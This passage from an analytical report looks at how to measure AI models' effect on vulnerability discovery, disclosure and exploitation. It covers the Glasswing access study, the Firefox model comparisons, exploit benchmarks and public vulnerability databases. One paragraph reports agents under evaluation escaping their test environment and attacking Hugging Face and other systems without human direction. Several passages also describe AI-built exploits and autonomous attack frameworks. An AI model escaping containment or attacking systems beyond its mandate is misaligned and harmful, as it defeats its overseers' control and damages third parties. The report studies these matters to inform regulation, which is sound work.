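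The sources agree more about the share of exploited flaws that are attacked on or before the day of publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) puts this share at 23.6% for 2024, so the fall from 29% in 2025 to 23% in early 2026 only brought it back to its earlier level. Neither VulnCheck's shares nor those from CISA's catalogue show a trend. Most of the long decline in Mandiant's mean came before AI could have played much of a role. The mean had already fallen to five days in 2023, when language models were not yet finding vulnerabilities in real software, and the series ends before the models of 2026.

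### Google's rise in exploited flaws

Google's threat intelligence group counts how many flaws attackers use, but doesn't measure how soon they use them. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports 141 exploited flaws for January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 67%, from 10.6 to 17.6, though Woollacott describes the growth as almost 100%.

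VulnCheck's monthly average rose by only 12%, from 74 in 2025 to 83 in the first half of 2026. Google's and VulnCheck's figures can both be right, because Google's list is much smaller and a third of VulnCheck's entries are flaws in content management systems, the software behind many websites. Google's figures also include July and August.

The growth in Google's data is mostly in n-days, which are flaws that already have a public patch. According to Mascellino, zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. Much of the rise in zero-days came from August, which had 22, while the other seven months averaged between nine and ten.

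Flaws that Google rates high-risk increased most, from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026, or four times as many per month. Google, as quoted by Greig, says it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches and demonstration code and turn them into working attacks. Google sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the explanation is consistent with the shift in VulnCheck's data towards attacks soon after publication.

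Google defines a zero-day as a flaw exploited before a patch was publicly available. If a flaw is patched on Monday, first attacked on Wednesday and given a CVE record on Friday, Google classes it as an n-day, but VulnCheck counts it among the flaws attacked by the day their CVE record was published. Google also warns that its counts can change as investigators discover past incidents.

### Attackers' own use of AI

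Attackers who exploit a flaw found by a defender's AI may not have used AI themselves. Hacktron AI, a research agent, found the BeyondTrust flaw on its own. After the flaw was disclosed, Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days and five more within a week. The published accounts don't show whether any of these groups used AI. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

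In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported a zero-day exploit that attackers had probably built with AI and meant for mass attacks, the first such case Google had identified. A flaw like this has no finder credit naming an AI, so Garrity's comparison would count it as an ordinary flaw. If attackers' use of AI grew quickly, the exploitation rate of ordinary flaws would rise and AI-found flaws would look safer by comparison. The 1.3% and 0.45% figures therefore don't measure whether models are helping attackers.

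By November, the evidence was about whole attacks. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) describes a shift towards autonomous attacks, and *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one attack framework, without human input, exploited flaws that had already been patched. These cases show that such attacks happen but not how common they are. Lbath and colleagues found that no source yet attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

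AI models have shown much more ability to exploit flaws in laboratory tests than in recorded attacks. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits within hours of starting from public patches. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. Yet public exploit code for new flaws appeared later in 2026, a median of five days after the CVE record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. Attackers may keep their best exploits private, so this doesn't rule out faster attacks.

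The number of published exploits doesn't measure attacks either. VulnCheck associates much of the 2025 growth in published exploits with AI-generated demonstration code, some of which doesn't work.

Investigators usually see the exploit and the damage, but not how the exploit was written. Incident response firms could record for each intrusion whether they had confirmed the use of AI, suspected it, found no sign of it or not checked. Suppose a firm investigates 200 intrusions and checks 150 of them for AI use, with 10 confirmed cases and 20 suspected ones. Attackers would have used AI in at least 10 of the 150 checked intrusions, or about 7%, and in 20% if all the suspicions were right. Attackers can remove the signs of AI use, so even the higher figure might be too low.

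Some incidents fit neither group. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment through an unknown vulnerability and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other systems. No human attacker directed the agents. A regulator should count such incidents separately because they result from failed containment rather than from criminals using AI.

### Reporting the number and the share

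VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows that the ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records, which peaked at 2.7% in late 2023, fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later. The ratio fell even though the number of newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 was 10% higher than in the previous six months. The number of CVE records grew by 45%, so the ratio fell by about a quarter (1.10 ÷ 1.45 = 0.76).

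Registering more flaws can lower the share that attackers use without making anyone safer. If attackers use 200 of 20,000 new flaws, the share is 1%. If issuers then register another 10,000 old flaws that nobody attacks, the share falls to 0.67%, but defenders still face the same 200. The share also depends on which catalogue of exploited flaws one uses. Google's 141 exploited flaws were 0.23% of the year's disclosures, about a sixth of VulnCheck's ratio.

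A regulator should publish both the number of recorded flaws that attackers are using and the share of all recorded flaws that they make up. Administrators can use the share to estimate how likely a newly recorded flaw is to be used in attacks, which helps them decide how urgently to treat it.

Both should cover the same flaws over a fixed follow-up period. For records published from January to March, a regulator could count the flaws that attackers first used within 90 days of publication, and list those already under attack on publication day in a separate column. The last of these flaws reaches 90 days on 29 June. Taking the figures on 30 September would leave time for late evidence, and every later quarter should get the same wait. The regulator could publish a 30-day version sooner, alongside EPSS forecasts.

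The sources of evidence also need to stay the same. Garrity links much of the growth in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and two other firms, which had begun registering many more flaws in WordPress plugins. Counting again with only the sources that contributed in both periods would show how much of a rise comes from better reporting.

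## Separating one model's effect from everything else

A typical chart of AI's effect on software security marks a model's release date and shows the number of CVE records climbing afterwards. Epoch AI counted around 1,550 High and Critical records from notable organisations in June 2026 and around 2,500 in July. The July figure is about five times the highest month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model's effect is only the part of this rise that comes from flaws nobody would have found and published without it.

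### Why a release date proves little

A chart that marks the model's arrival at 7 April can place it too late, because Project Glasswing's launch partners had the model before then. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms' disclosures in March were nearly double their 2025 average.

Other models came out at almost the same time: Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, GPT-5.5 a week later and DeepSeek's V4 the day after that. Monthly data can't separate the effects of these releases from each other or from that of the Mythos announcement.

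Disclosure also lags discovery, often by months, so a model's finds can become public at the same time as newer models' finds. Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities "a lagging indicator" of what its models can do.

More people were also searching for vulnerabilities, and they had more computing power. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders credited in 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits for Anthropic's models, and that OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the total. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them.

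Steady growth can also look like the effect of a model launch. According to Lbath and colleagues, the number of records that credit an AI grew by a factor of 8.8 a year between July 2025 and September 2026, or about 20% a month. At that rate, the monthly count would be 44% higher two months after any given date, whether or not a model launched then.

A chart like this is better for ruling out an effect than for proving one. If disclosures had stayed flat for six months after the launch, it would be hard to believe that the model had greatly increased them.

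### Firms with access and firms without it

A comparison group helps remove changes that affect everyone. If firms with and without the model would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the firms with access is the effect of that access. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, studied Project Glasswing by comparing firms that had access through it with firms that did not. The group with access consists of the twelve launch partners plus IBM, 13 firms in all. The comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms have barred these firms from all its models since September 2025. The data cover October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

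The averages show how the method works. The Glasswing firms published 29.2 vulnerabilities per firm per month before they had access and 115.5 afterwards, or 3.96 times as many. The Chinese firms' combined total rose from 157.2 a month to 192.7, or 1.23 times as many. Dividing 3.96 by 1.23 gives 3.2, so the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 220% relative to the comparison group.

Mosk's main estimate is lower, because it comes from a regression that counts each firm equally instead of letting the largest dominate:

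log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β × Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Nᵢₜ is the number of vulnerabilities that firm *i* published in month *t*. The formula adds 1 because some firms published none and zero has no logarithm. αᵢ is the firm's usual level, and δₜ is whatever raised or lowered every firm's count that month. Glasswingᵢ × Postₜ is 1 if the firm has access that month and 0 otherwise. It becomes 1 in April for the launch partners and in May for IBM. The coefficient of interest, β, is the extra growth that came with access, and εᵢₜ is what the equation doesn't explain.

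The regression gives β = 0.784, which is a difference in logarithms. Raising *e* to that power converts it to a ratio of 2.19, so the Glasswing firms published about 120% more vulnerabilities than they would have if they had grown like the Chinese firms. From a starting point of 29 a month, that is about 36 extra vulnerabilities a month per firm, or roughly 470 a month for all 13.

A placebo test checks whether the method finds effects that aren't there. Mosk repeated the analysis with an imaginary launch in April 2025 and got −0.034, which is close to zero, so the large American firms don't pull ahead every spring.

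A second check compares the gap between the two groups across the months before the launch. From October to January, the gap was between 0.48 lower and 0.03 higher than in February 2026, the last month before the partners had the model. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the largest is more than half the size of the main effect, so this check could easily miss a moderate trend that had already begun.

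### From 40% to 210%

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. The table converts Mosk's coefficients to percentages, except for the comparison with the 27 named firms, where the study gives the percentage directly.

| Version of the analysis | Coefficient | Implied rise in disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression, which gives large firms more weight | 1.136 | about 210% |
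| Main estimate | 0.784 | about 120% |
| Allowing the Glasswing firms their own long-term trend | 0.687 | about 100% |
| Only the 27 Chinese firms identified by name | not given | about 90% |
| Separate step for Claude Opus 4.6 from February | 0.486 | about 63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms as the comparison, to May 2026 | 0.339 | about 40% |

From the same starting point of 29 a month, the lowest estimate implies about 150 extra disclosures a month for the 13 firms, and the highest implies about 800. A regulator who quotes 120% should also quote the range.

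The Poisson estimate is higher because vulnerability counts grew most at two very large firms. Microsoft's count rose from about 100 a month before the launch to 592 in June to September, and Google's rose from 70 to 671. The Poisson estimate better measures the total number of extra flaws, while the main estimate is closer to what happened at a typical Glasswing firm.

The Poisson version also avoids a weakness of the main regression, which adds 1 to each firm's count before taking the logarithm. This hides growth at firms that publish almost nothing, as many of the Chinese firms do. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 vulnerabilities a month barely changes the logged value, while a rise from 100 to 200 changes it a lot. If every firm had doubled its disclosures, the main regression would wrongly show an advantage for firms that already disclosed many vulnerabilities. The Poisson version still finds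 a large effect, so this weakness can't explain the result.

The 40% estimate is low for two reasons. First, the comparison has to stop in May because Anthropic gave the model to about 150 more organisations in June. It therefore covers only the first two months and misses the summer, when disclosures rose most. Second, the comparison firms, which include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, could use the public American models that Chinese firms could not, so the estimate is closer to the effect of having Mythos Preview instead of the next best model. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% fall to a rise of about 107%.

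Some of these firms may have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations with early access. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 vulnerabilities a month to 67 in April and May and 719 in June to September. If Oracle was one of the unnamed organisations, it doesn't belong in the comparison group, and the 40% is too low. Otherwise, a firm can apparently more than double its disclosures in two months without Mythos Preview.

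Thirteen firms is also a small group. Mosk calculated the uncertainty of the main estimate in twelve ways. A typical interval that allows for the small group runs from an increase of about 40% to one of about 240%, and one of the twelve intervals includes zero effect.

### Selection, Chinese rules and other AI tools

The firms Anthropic chose are some of the world's largest software producers. They have big security teams and a lot of old code, so they could probably do more with the model than most companies. Even if the estimate is right for them, it doesn't show what would happen if ordinary firms got the same access.

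The Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Since September 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix is available. A constant difference in rules doesn't bias the result, but a change in spring 2026 would. Mosk looked for signs of a change and found that publication had risen, whereas a clampdown would have reduced it. Chinese vendors went from publishing 46 flaws a month in their own products to 62, and independent issuers went from 99 to 123.

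In one unusual drop, VulDB, an independent issuer that handles many reports about Chinese products, went from assigning 172 identifiers for those products in April to 18 in July. The number recovered in August. Nothing suggests a link with Anthropic, but the drop makes activity in the comparison group look lower than it was, which raises the estimates somewhat.

Separating Mythos Preview's effect from that of other AI tools is harder. The Glasswing firms, unlike the Chinese firms, could use Opus 4.6 from 5 February. When Mosk added a separate step for February onwards, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 0.784 to 0.486, and the estimate for the February step was 0.452. This split probably understates Mythos Preview's effect, because its early use in March counts towards the February step. Adding a step cannot separate its effect from that of Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which came out within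 16 days of the launch.

The finder credits suggest that other tools also mattered. The average Glasswing firm's own teams went from about 4 credited finds a month to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that Mythos Preview worked. But finds by individuals with no stated employer also tripled, from 11 per firm to 33, and independent researchers had no access to the model. Relative to the Chinese firms, finds by these individuals rose by about 75%. Most likely, newcomers used public models to search well-known American software for vulnerabilities, so some of the 120% is probably the effect of AI in general.

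Mosk followed 7,237 external researchers who had credits from 2024. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the decline may continue a trend that began in 2025. If Glasswing did cause researchers to move to other vendors' code, it also increased the number of flaws found there, so comparing Glasswing firms with those vendors understates its total effect.

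In the study, access roughly doubled disclosures at these firms, compared with firms that had no American frontier models. Because the comparison firms lacked all such models, the increase can't be attributed to Mythos Preview alone. Disclosures also differ from discoveries. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, and most of what the partners found in the first month was still unpublished in May, so the effect on discovery could be much larger than the effect on disclosures.

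### Severity, fixing and attacks in the same study

High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their expected number, or 23 extra per firm per month, so the extra disclosures were not mostly minor. Mosk counts a flaw as high-impact if its CVSS impact component is above the median. Flaws that an attacker can use remotely without a login roughly doubled, as did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. This last increase suggests that the growth went beyond the crashes and memory errors that AI finds most easily.

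The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. This suggests that vendors were not just clearing out old reports. However, a vendor can wait to reserve an identifier until its fix is ready, so the time since discovery may be longer than 22 days.

Mosk detected no slowdown in fixing. For flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors, the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at Glasswing firms relative to others. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to package fixes for their users. Like the other evidence on time to fix, these figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed.

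The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers used within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4%. The share fell because the firms published many more flaws that nobody was attacking. The number of flaws attackers used within three months of publication stayed at around 6.5 of each month's flaws before and after the launch, so the drop of about two thirds in the share doesn't mean the danger fell by as much.

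The evidence that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same is weak. For flaws exploited within three months, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 68% to a rise of about 38%. The Chinese firms are also a poor comparison, because the first evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after publication for their products, but on the day of publication for the Glasswing firms. Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive rather than established. The study gives no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers in the first few months, but it also doesn't show that they prevented any attacks.

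### The same browser, searched by two models

A more direct way to compare two models is to have both search the same program. The closest real example is Firefox. Mythos Preview found 271 bugs in Firefox 150, which Anthropic describes as over ten times more than Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148.

The ratio between the two models' results depends on whether one counts issues, CVE identifiers or high-severity bugs. Intel 471, a threat intelligence firm, writes that the Opus 4.6 search produced 112 issues, of which 22 received CVE identifiers and 14 were high severity. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity and explains that Mozilla groups bugs found internally under a few shared CVE records.

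| Unit | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records for one, bugs for the other | 22 | 271 | 12.3 |
| High-severity bugs | 14 | 180 | 12.9 |
| All issues or bugs | 112 | 271 | 2.4 |
| CVE records | 22 | 3 | 0.14 |

Anthropic's "over ten times" figure appears to compare bugs with CVE records. The high-severity row is the most sensible comparison and happens to give nearly the same ratio. A regulator who relied on the CVE List, as in the last row, would conclude that the newer model had found one seventh as much as the older one.

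Effort and tooling differed between the models. According to Intel 471, the Opus 4.6 figures come from a two-week collaboration in February. Mozilla built its own harness, the software around a model that gives it tasks and lets it run tests, only after fixing the bugs from that collaboration. The harness set many copies of the model to work on different files at once and checked the results against known bugs. Mozilla credits the improvement to both better models and much better techniques for using them, but does not say how much each contributed. It also found what it calls an impressive amount of new vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6 in the new harness, but gives no number.

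Mozilla's April fixes give a rough indication of how much Mythos Preview contributed. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found the announced 271, and outsiders reported 41. Internal work found the other 111, with roughly a third each from Mythos Preview, other models in the same harness, and other techniques. Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 bugs and the other models for about 37.

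That is a ratio of eight to one with the same tools, but Mozilla doesn't report how much computing each model got, and it presumably gave most of the work to the best one. The remaining 115 bugs are four or five times a normal month's total, so Firefox would have had a record month even if Mythos Preview had found nothing and nobody had used the freed time to look for more bugs.

The order of the searches also matters, because flaws removed after one search are no longer there for the next to find. This put Mythos Preview at a slight disadvantage in Firefox and perhaps a much larger one in curl, which had already used several AI scanners before its Mythos scan in May. That scan turned up one vulnerability and four false alarms. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier models had already found whatever Mythos Preview could find. But the serious flaw that OSS Scanner found in September shows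 that the code was less secure than the May result suggested.

A fair test of two models would cost little compared with the programmes it would help evaluate. Mozilla says swapping one model for another is trivial once the harness exists. A vendor could give both models the same version of the code, the same harness and the same budget, and have reviewers judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. The code should be newer than both models' training data, which may otherwise include published fixes. Running the old model in the new harness would show how much of the improvement comes from the tools.

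### Fixed tests and cheap models

Fixed tests give every model the same task under the same conditions. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a description of each flaw and tries to build an attack, and the score reflects how far it gets through 16 steps. Mosk cites scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, one of the strongest Chinese models at the time. Anthropic supported the test's development, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also uses it.

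Epoch AI combined about fifteen such tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some early comparisons had found it no better than GPT-5.5, partly because they tested a weaker version from before the April release. Test results therefore need to state the exact model version, as do credits for finding a vulnerability.

These tests mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws, but the rise in CVE records depends on how well models find new ones. Epoch AI knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, but that its advantage in discovery on a fixed budget was uncertain. The two skills are related because a model that can build a working attack can prove that its finding is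 real, and so raises fewer false alarms.

*HoF-Bench* tests whether models can find flaws, using 95 that AISLE's AI systems had already found. The company tested ten models that cost at most $1.50 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text) and gave each four attempts. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and six of the ten found at least 50. In nearly two thirds of the cases where a model found a flaw, it missed that flaw in at least one other attempt.

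Running each model four times instead of once found 12 to 20 more flaws per model. Mixing models helped further. Twelve runs spread over three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four runs of the strongest model found 65 for $128. If a company switches to a new model and also triples its number of runs, the number of flaws it finds can rise sharply even if the new model is no better. A fair test should run each model several times and report both the average per run and the combined total.

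The *HoF-Bench* results don't show that cheap models can replace expensive ones. The study gave the models the one to seven files that contained each flaw, typically about 900 lines in all, whereas Mythos Preview often has to find the right place among millions of lines. The study also included no frontier model in the search, so its results don't show how much better one would do.

Any one model's advantage is also temporary. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out in August, four months after Glasswing's partners got Mythos Preview. In a test by Anthropic that Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. From August on, a comparison group of firms without Mythos Preview may therefore include firms with similar abilities.

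### Estimating how many flaws are left

All of these methods measure how much a model adds to the search. The overlap between two independent searches can help to answer a different question, whether software is running out of flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one search of a program finds 200 flaws and another finds 150, with 60 in both lists.

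1. The second search found 60 of the 200 flaws on the first list, or 30%.
2. If it found 30% of all flaws in the program, its 150 finds are 30% of the total.
3. The total is therefore 150 ÷ 0.30 = 500. The general formula is the first count times the second, divided by the overlap: 200 × 150 ÷ 60.

Together the searches found 290 different flaws (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 of the estimated 500 remain undiscovered. Chance alone could make the estimated total too high or too low by about 80.

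The estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. In *HoF-Bench*, each of the ten models found the same 21 flaws in at least one run, but no model found 11 others, even with extra background information about the code. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C. When searchers miss the same hard flaws, the flaws they find in common are mostly easy ones, and the estimated total is too low.

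The error can be large. A program might have 300 easy flaws, each of which a search has a 60% chance of finding, and 700 hard ones, each with a 3% chance. Two searches would each find about 201 flaws, with about 109 on both lists. The formula would then give a total of about 370, when there are actually 1,000. It is safest to treat the result as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. If the searchers divide the code between them, their findings will hardly overlap, even if there are few flaws. Reviewers will also undercount the overlap if they fail to notice that two reports describe the same flaw. The searches should therefore cover the same code without coordination, use models from different developers, and preferably include a human team or a fuzzer, which miss different flaws than a model does.

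Nobody has published an estimate of this kind for a major program with the models of 2026, though the data exist. Mozilla, for instance, knows which of its bugs each model found. Public records are less suitable because they normally list each flaw once, under whoever reported it first. Collisions do sometimes become public. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in PHP, a language many websites run on, that three parties reported within six weeks in October. More frequent collisions could mean that flaws are getting scarcer, or only that more people are using similar models.

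### What the age of flaws shows

Another hint is that Lbath and colleagues found a 6- to 11-fold rise in severe flaws at least ten years old. Mozilla's examples include a 15-year-old bug in how Firefox handles captions on web forms and a 20-year-old bug in a system for transforming documents. Years of human review and automated testing had missed both.

The large number of old flaws found could mean that the supply is not running out, but it could also mark the start of a clean-up. A better tool first uncovers flaws that earlier tools missed, and then the old flaws gradually run out while new code keeps adding young ones. A fall in the number of old flaws found with the same amount of searching would suggest depletion. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign of exhaustion by October, and Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet exhausted the supply of flaws in Firefox.

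The trend towards older flaws may also not hold everywhere, since few records outside the Linux kernel have a date for the faulty code. For closed-source commercial products, Mosk used the number of affected versions as a rough substitute for age. At the Glasswing firms, the number of flaws present in more versions than the median rose by about 80%, less than the 120% for all flaws. So there is no sign that long-lived flaws make up a growing share at those firms, although a recent flaw can also affect many versions if the vendor releases new ones often.

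The number of flaws in a program depends on how many its developers add in new code as well as how many they fix. If a program contains 500 flaws, and its developers fix 100 a year while adding 80, the total falls by only 20 a year. A model that doubles the number of fixes to 200 would cut the total by 120 a year, six times as fast. A count of fixes alone would show only a doubling, so researchers need to repeat any estimate of the remaining flaws regularly, using the current version of the code.

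### Which method to use when

Fixed tests are the only option before a release. They take days, and the results can show a regulator that a model is much better at building attacks than its predecessors. The results aren't enough to predict how many flaws people will find with the model, because that also depends on money, tools and the number of people searching.

The same-code comparison is best in the first weeks after a release, when public records still mostly reflect older work. A regulator could agree in advance with the maintainers of five or ten important programs to run each new model and the previous one on their code with a fixed budget. This comparison most clearly shows how much better a model is at finding flaws. If the two models come from different developers, the overlap in their findings can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. That estimate is worth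 repeating about once a year.

Comparing firms that have a model with similar firms that don't is the best method for measuring what happened in the real world. It takes at least six months because disclosure is slow, and measuring the effect on attacks takes longer because attacks are rare. The method only works while some comparable firms lack access, so if a developer releases the model to everybody on the same day, a regulator has to rely on the other methods.

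Staged releases offer a much better way to isolate one model's effect than any used so far. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it could have randomly chosen half to get access at once and given the rest access three months later. The two groups would have been similar in size, country and access to other models, so the difference between their results would have been very close to the effect of Mythos Preview alone. But half of the organisations would have had to defend their software without it for three months, which is hard to justify unless the developer lacks the capacity to serve everyone at once.

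## Collecting the data and setting up a regular report

AI developers, software vendors and maintainers already hold most of the data missing from the public record, but few of them have to share any of it. For example, Anthropic presumably knows which version of Claude found the Ghost flaw, Microsoft knows how many flaws its staff have found but not fixed, and curl's maintainers know why they rejected a report.

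| Missing data | Who holds it | Can a regulator get it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, computing spent, date of discovery | The AI developer, or whoever ran the model | By agreement only, though Anthropic publishes some dates |
| Flaws a company found in its own products, including silent fixes | The vendor | By agreement only |
| Reasons for rejecting or delaying a report | The maintainer | Yes for projects that handle reports in public, otherwise by asking |
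| Reports of the same flaw by different finders | Coordinators and bounty platforms | By agreement only |
| Number of machines with the fix | Vendors whose software updates itself, and organisations that manage their own updates | By agreement only |
| Attacks | Victims, incident response firms and governments | Partly, from known-exploited catalogues |

Vulnerabilities that independent researchers find with AI are the hardest to trace. An AI developer may be able to see that a researcher searched some code for flaws, but not what the researcher did with the results, and the researcher has no duty to tell anyone.

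### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a separate clearinghouse for AI-found flaws. It takes in vulnerability reports from many industries, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the fixes. The Treasury houses it, with support from CISA and the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes a coordinating body that doesn't order companies to fix anything.

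Reports arrive through VINCE, a coordinated disclosure platform that Carnegie Mellon University hosted from 2020. On 17 September, CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

The launch announcement names no companies, gives no number of reports and doesn't list the information that Gold Eagle collects. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) says that people can report through VINCE anonymously, so a report may not even identify who found the vulnerability. The platform presumably stores the date a report arrives, but a regulator can't assume that it stores the date of discovery or the AI model used. CISA says VINCE-NT has clearer reporting fields than its predecessor, and adding a field for the model and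 its version would be a small change.

Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch doubted that Gold Eagle would see enough flaws to matter. Dan Lorenc, head of the security firm Chainguard, expects people to keep reporting to vendors and maintainers first. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, said that the university team behind VINCE had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The move to CISA doesn't by itself add analysts. Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for attackers, and that researchers don't trust the Treasury the way they trust CISA and the university team.

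Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in because he thought the private sector was doing the job well. Industry groups have set up their own hubs, including Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat), Akrites (the Linux Foundation) and Athena (Chainguard), so some of the critics have a competing project or product. But Lorenc and Moussouris also saw possible benefits, such as telling operators which patches to install first and checking reports before they reach maintainers.

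With such partial coverage, the number of reports in Gold Eagle will mostly reflect how many organisations take part. Its data on duplicates could be more valuable. Removing duplicates is one of its stated functions, so its records will show how often separate finders report the same flaw, which public records rarely do. A regulator needs that overlap to estimate how many flaws remain. However, Gold Eagle also tries to prevent participants from scanning the same software. This would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high, so Gold Eagle should leave a few programs out of the coordination.

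Moussouris advised the government to set a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The government could still build one from the reports VINCE received before July, by measuring how long each report took to reach a vendor and how long a fix took.

Companies may also hold back reports for legal reasons. In *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* (GovCIO Media & Research), Shane Barney of Keeper Security says there is little detail about how the law would protect a company that reports a flaw, and that this protection matters most before a fix exists. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Act covers liability, confidentiality and regulatory enforcement, but was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress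 renewed it. Companies share more when nobody can use the data against them, so such protection helps regulators measure vulnerabilities but makes it harder for them to penalise companies.

### Repairing the public databases

The NVD and the CVE List are both under review. In May, the inspector general of the US Department of Commerce, which oversees NIST, published an *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) and asked for an action plan within 60 days. *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, summarises the findings as significant operational and governance failures.

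On 12 August NIST asked the public how to rebuild the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and comments closed on 13 October. The request contains 30 questions, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), including which tasks AI can do and which need human review. NIST is already working on V-etalon, an AI tool to help add information to records, according to its announcement *Shaping the NVD for the Future*. NIST doesn't promise there to add fields for who found a vulnerability or which AI model was used.

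*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), from the disclosure project disclose.io, points out that NIST can't fix everything itself, because the quality of a record depends mostly on the issuer and the CVE Program's rules. To fix finder credits, for example, issuers have to fill in the credits field, and NIST has to add one to the NVD's format.

The same article calls for published error rates and for labels that separate AI-generated information from information a person has reviewed. Those labels would also help a regulator distinguish a change in scoring from a change in severity. If V-etalon or a similar tool starts scoring flaws next spring and tends to score them half a point higher than analysts do, the share of High and Critical flaws will rise even if the flaws are no more severe. With labels, a regulator could calculate that share separately for AI-generated scores and scores a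 person has reviewed.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and the Software Safety Institute answered NIST's request together. Their joint response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE ecosystem, of which the NVD is one part. That wider scope makes sense for measuring AI's effect on security, because a better NVD can't supply a finder's name that the CVE's issuer never recorded.

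CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, published its own plan for better records on 22 September. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the plan's four dimensions: governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. CISA suggests measuring the share of records that meet defined quality criteria and how often issuers have to correct a record after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines. If the criteria included a completed credits field, CISA would regularly publish the share of records that name a finder. Missing finder names limit counts of AI-found flaws more than any other factor.

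### Reporting duties in Europe and for AI developers

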